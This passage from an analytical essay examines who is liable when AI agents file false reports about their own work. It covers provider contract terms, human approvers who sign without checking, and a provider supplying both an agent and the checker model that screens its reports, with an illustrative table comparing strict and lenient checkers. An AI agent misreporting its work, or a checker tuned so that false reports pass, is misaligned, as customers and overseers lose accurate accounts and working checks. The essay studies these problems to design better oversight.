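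In October 2026 two US senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies liable for hacking by agents they build or run. The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A false report that harms a client without any hacking would still fall under ordinary law. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes a panel that month where experts pointed out that crimes usually require a particular state of mind, and that an agent can do harm that nobody intended. Executives can benefit from that requirement, because if an agent's false report persuades them that the accounts are right, they don't knowingly certify wrong ones.

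### What the contract leaves with the customer

None of these court cases concerned an agent's report to its own user about its own work. In that situation, the user has a contract with the provider, usually one that favours the provider. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all actions that its services take on their behalf. Anthropic's *k12 terms* say that customers should not rely on factual claims in a model's output without checking them independently. Dickinson Wright describes other terms, from a large provider it doesn't name, that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

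The security firm may therefore have to compensate its client and be unable to recover anything from the developer. The Munich judgment is of limited help to the firm, because the publishers in that case had never agreed to check Google's summaries, whereas the firm accepted the provider's terms.

Such terms are reasonable up to a point, because a developer can't know whether a customer will use a report for a school newsletter or a payments system. But a warning to check everything is a poor substitute for an accurate report, especially if the provider sells the agent as a way to save the customer's time.

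### Signing without reading

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's work. That gives an injured client someone to sue, but the approver may not have checked the work.

People have also signed statements about work they had not checked. During the American foreclosure crisis, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which left about a minute for each if he did nothing else. Many were sworn statements that he had personal knowledge of a borrower's debt, though he had not checked the records. In 2012 five large lenders, including GMAC's parent company, agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses. The signatures helped establish who was responsible, but they had not protected borrowers from errors.

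The evidence on agents is thinner, but it supports the same conclusion. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers, published by the software company Sonar in January 2026, 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits from publicising this gap. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which is not obviously worse.

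Better AI can also make people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality on job applications. Recruiters who were told their AI was very good put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those told theirs was weaker. None of this measures how often people compare an agent's final report with its log. The closest evidence comes from interviews that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, in which developers said they relied on spot checks.

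Liability gives the person who signs a report a reason to check it, but this only helps if they have time. Suppose comparing one report with its log takes 20 minutes and an employee has to approve 30 reports a day. Proper checking would take ten hours, so holding the employee liable would mostly make them anxious about signing reports they hadn't properly checked. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. The employer should be liable because it set the workload.

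An employer can also require signers to state what they checked, instead of just writing "Approved". Someone else can test a statement such as "I compared the list of files with the log and read ten of them myself", and a signer who hadn't done the work would have to lie to make it. Section 302 takes a similar approach, because a chief executive can't examine every invoice but can answer for the system for checking them.

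The employer could also slip in reports with known false claims and count how many the signers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. The test takes some working time, but without it the employer can't tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

### When one company supplies the agent and the checker

A company may buy an agent and the model that checks the agent's reports from the same provider. The two models may miss the same errors, but the arrangement also creates a commercial problem. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 reports contain a false claim, and the provider can make its checker strict or lenient.

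| Checker | False reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | False reports that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18 | 15 | 2 |
| Lenient | 8 | 2 | 12 |

The strict checker raises 33 warnings, which make the agent look bad and take up the customer's time. The lenient one raises ten, and the customer may conclude that the agent is reliable. Engineers at the provider could gradually arrive at the lenient setting without anyone intending it, simply by responding to complaints about false alarms, much as auditors may drift towards a client's view.

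Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why* makes a broader form of this objection. It argues that the same institution builds an AI system, decides what counts as reliable, tests the system and announces the result, while the accountant who signs the final work stays liable. This fairly describes a provider's own tests, but the article goes too far in saying that no outsider examines these systems. OverclaimBench, for example, came from outside the companies whose models it tested. The article also supports its case with a chatbot's admission that users can't fully verify its reliability, which is inconsistent with arguing against trusting what AI systems say about themselves.

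Providers can reply that a bad checker would lose them customers. They also know their own models best, and those that charge by use earn more when customers run more checks. These incentives are real, but the threat of losing customers works only if customers discover what the checker missed, and they may not even know which model does the checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander sensibly treat a checker as not independent when its independence is unknown, but their grading still has to assume that providers tell the truth about what the agent and the checker share.

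A customer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the provider's checker and a competitor's on the same reports, whose errors the customer already knows. If the provider's checker does better, the customer has good reason to use it despite the conflict of interest. The customer should keep the test reports private and repeat the test after updates, since the provider may change the setting.

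Providers could also accept part of the loss. If a provider promised to pay €1,000 for each false report that got past its checker, the strict setting would cost it €20 per report on average and the lenient one €120. The promise would cost less for a provider with a good checker, so customers could treat a provider's willingness to make it as some evidence of the checker's quality, as investors do when a company pays for an audit. Full compensation would give customers little reason to check reports themselves, so a promise to cover half the loss would probably work better.
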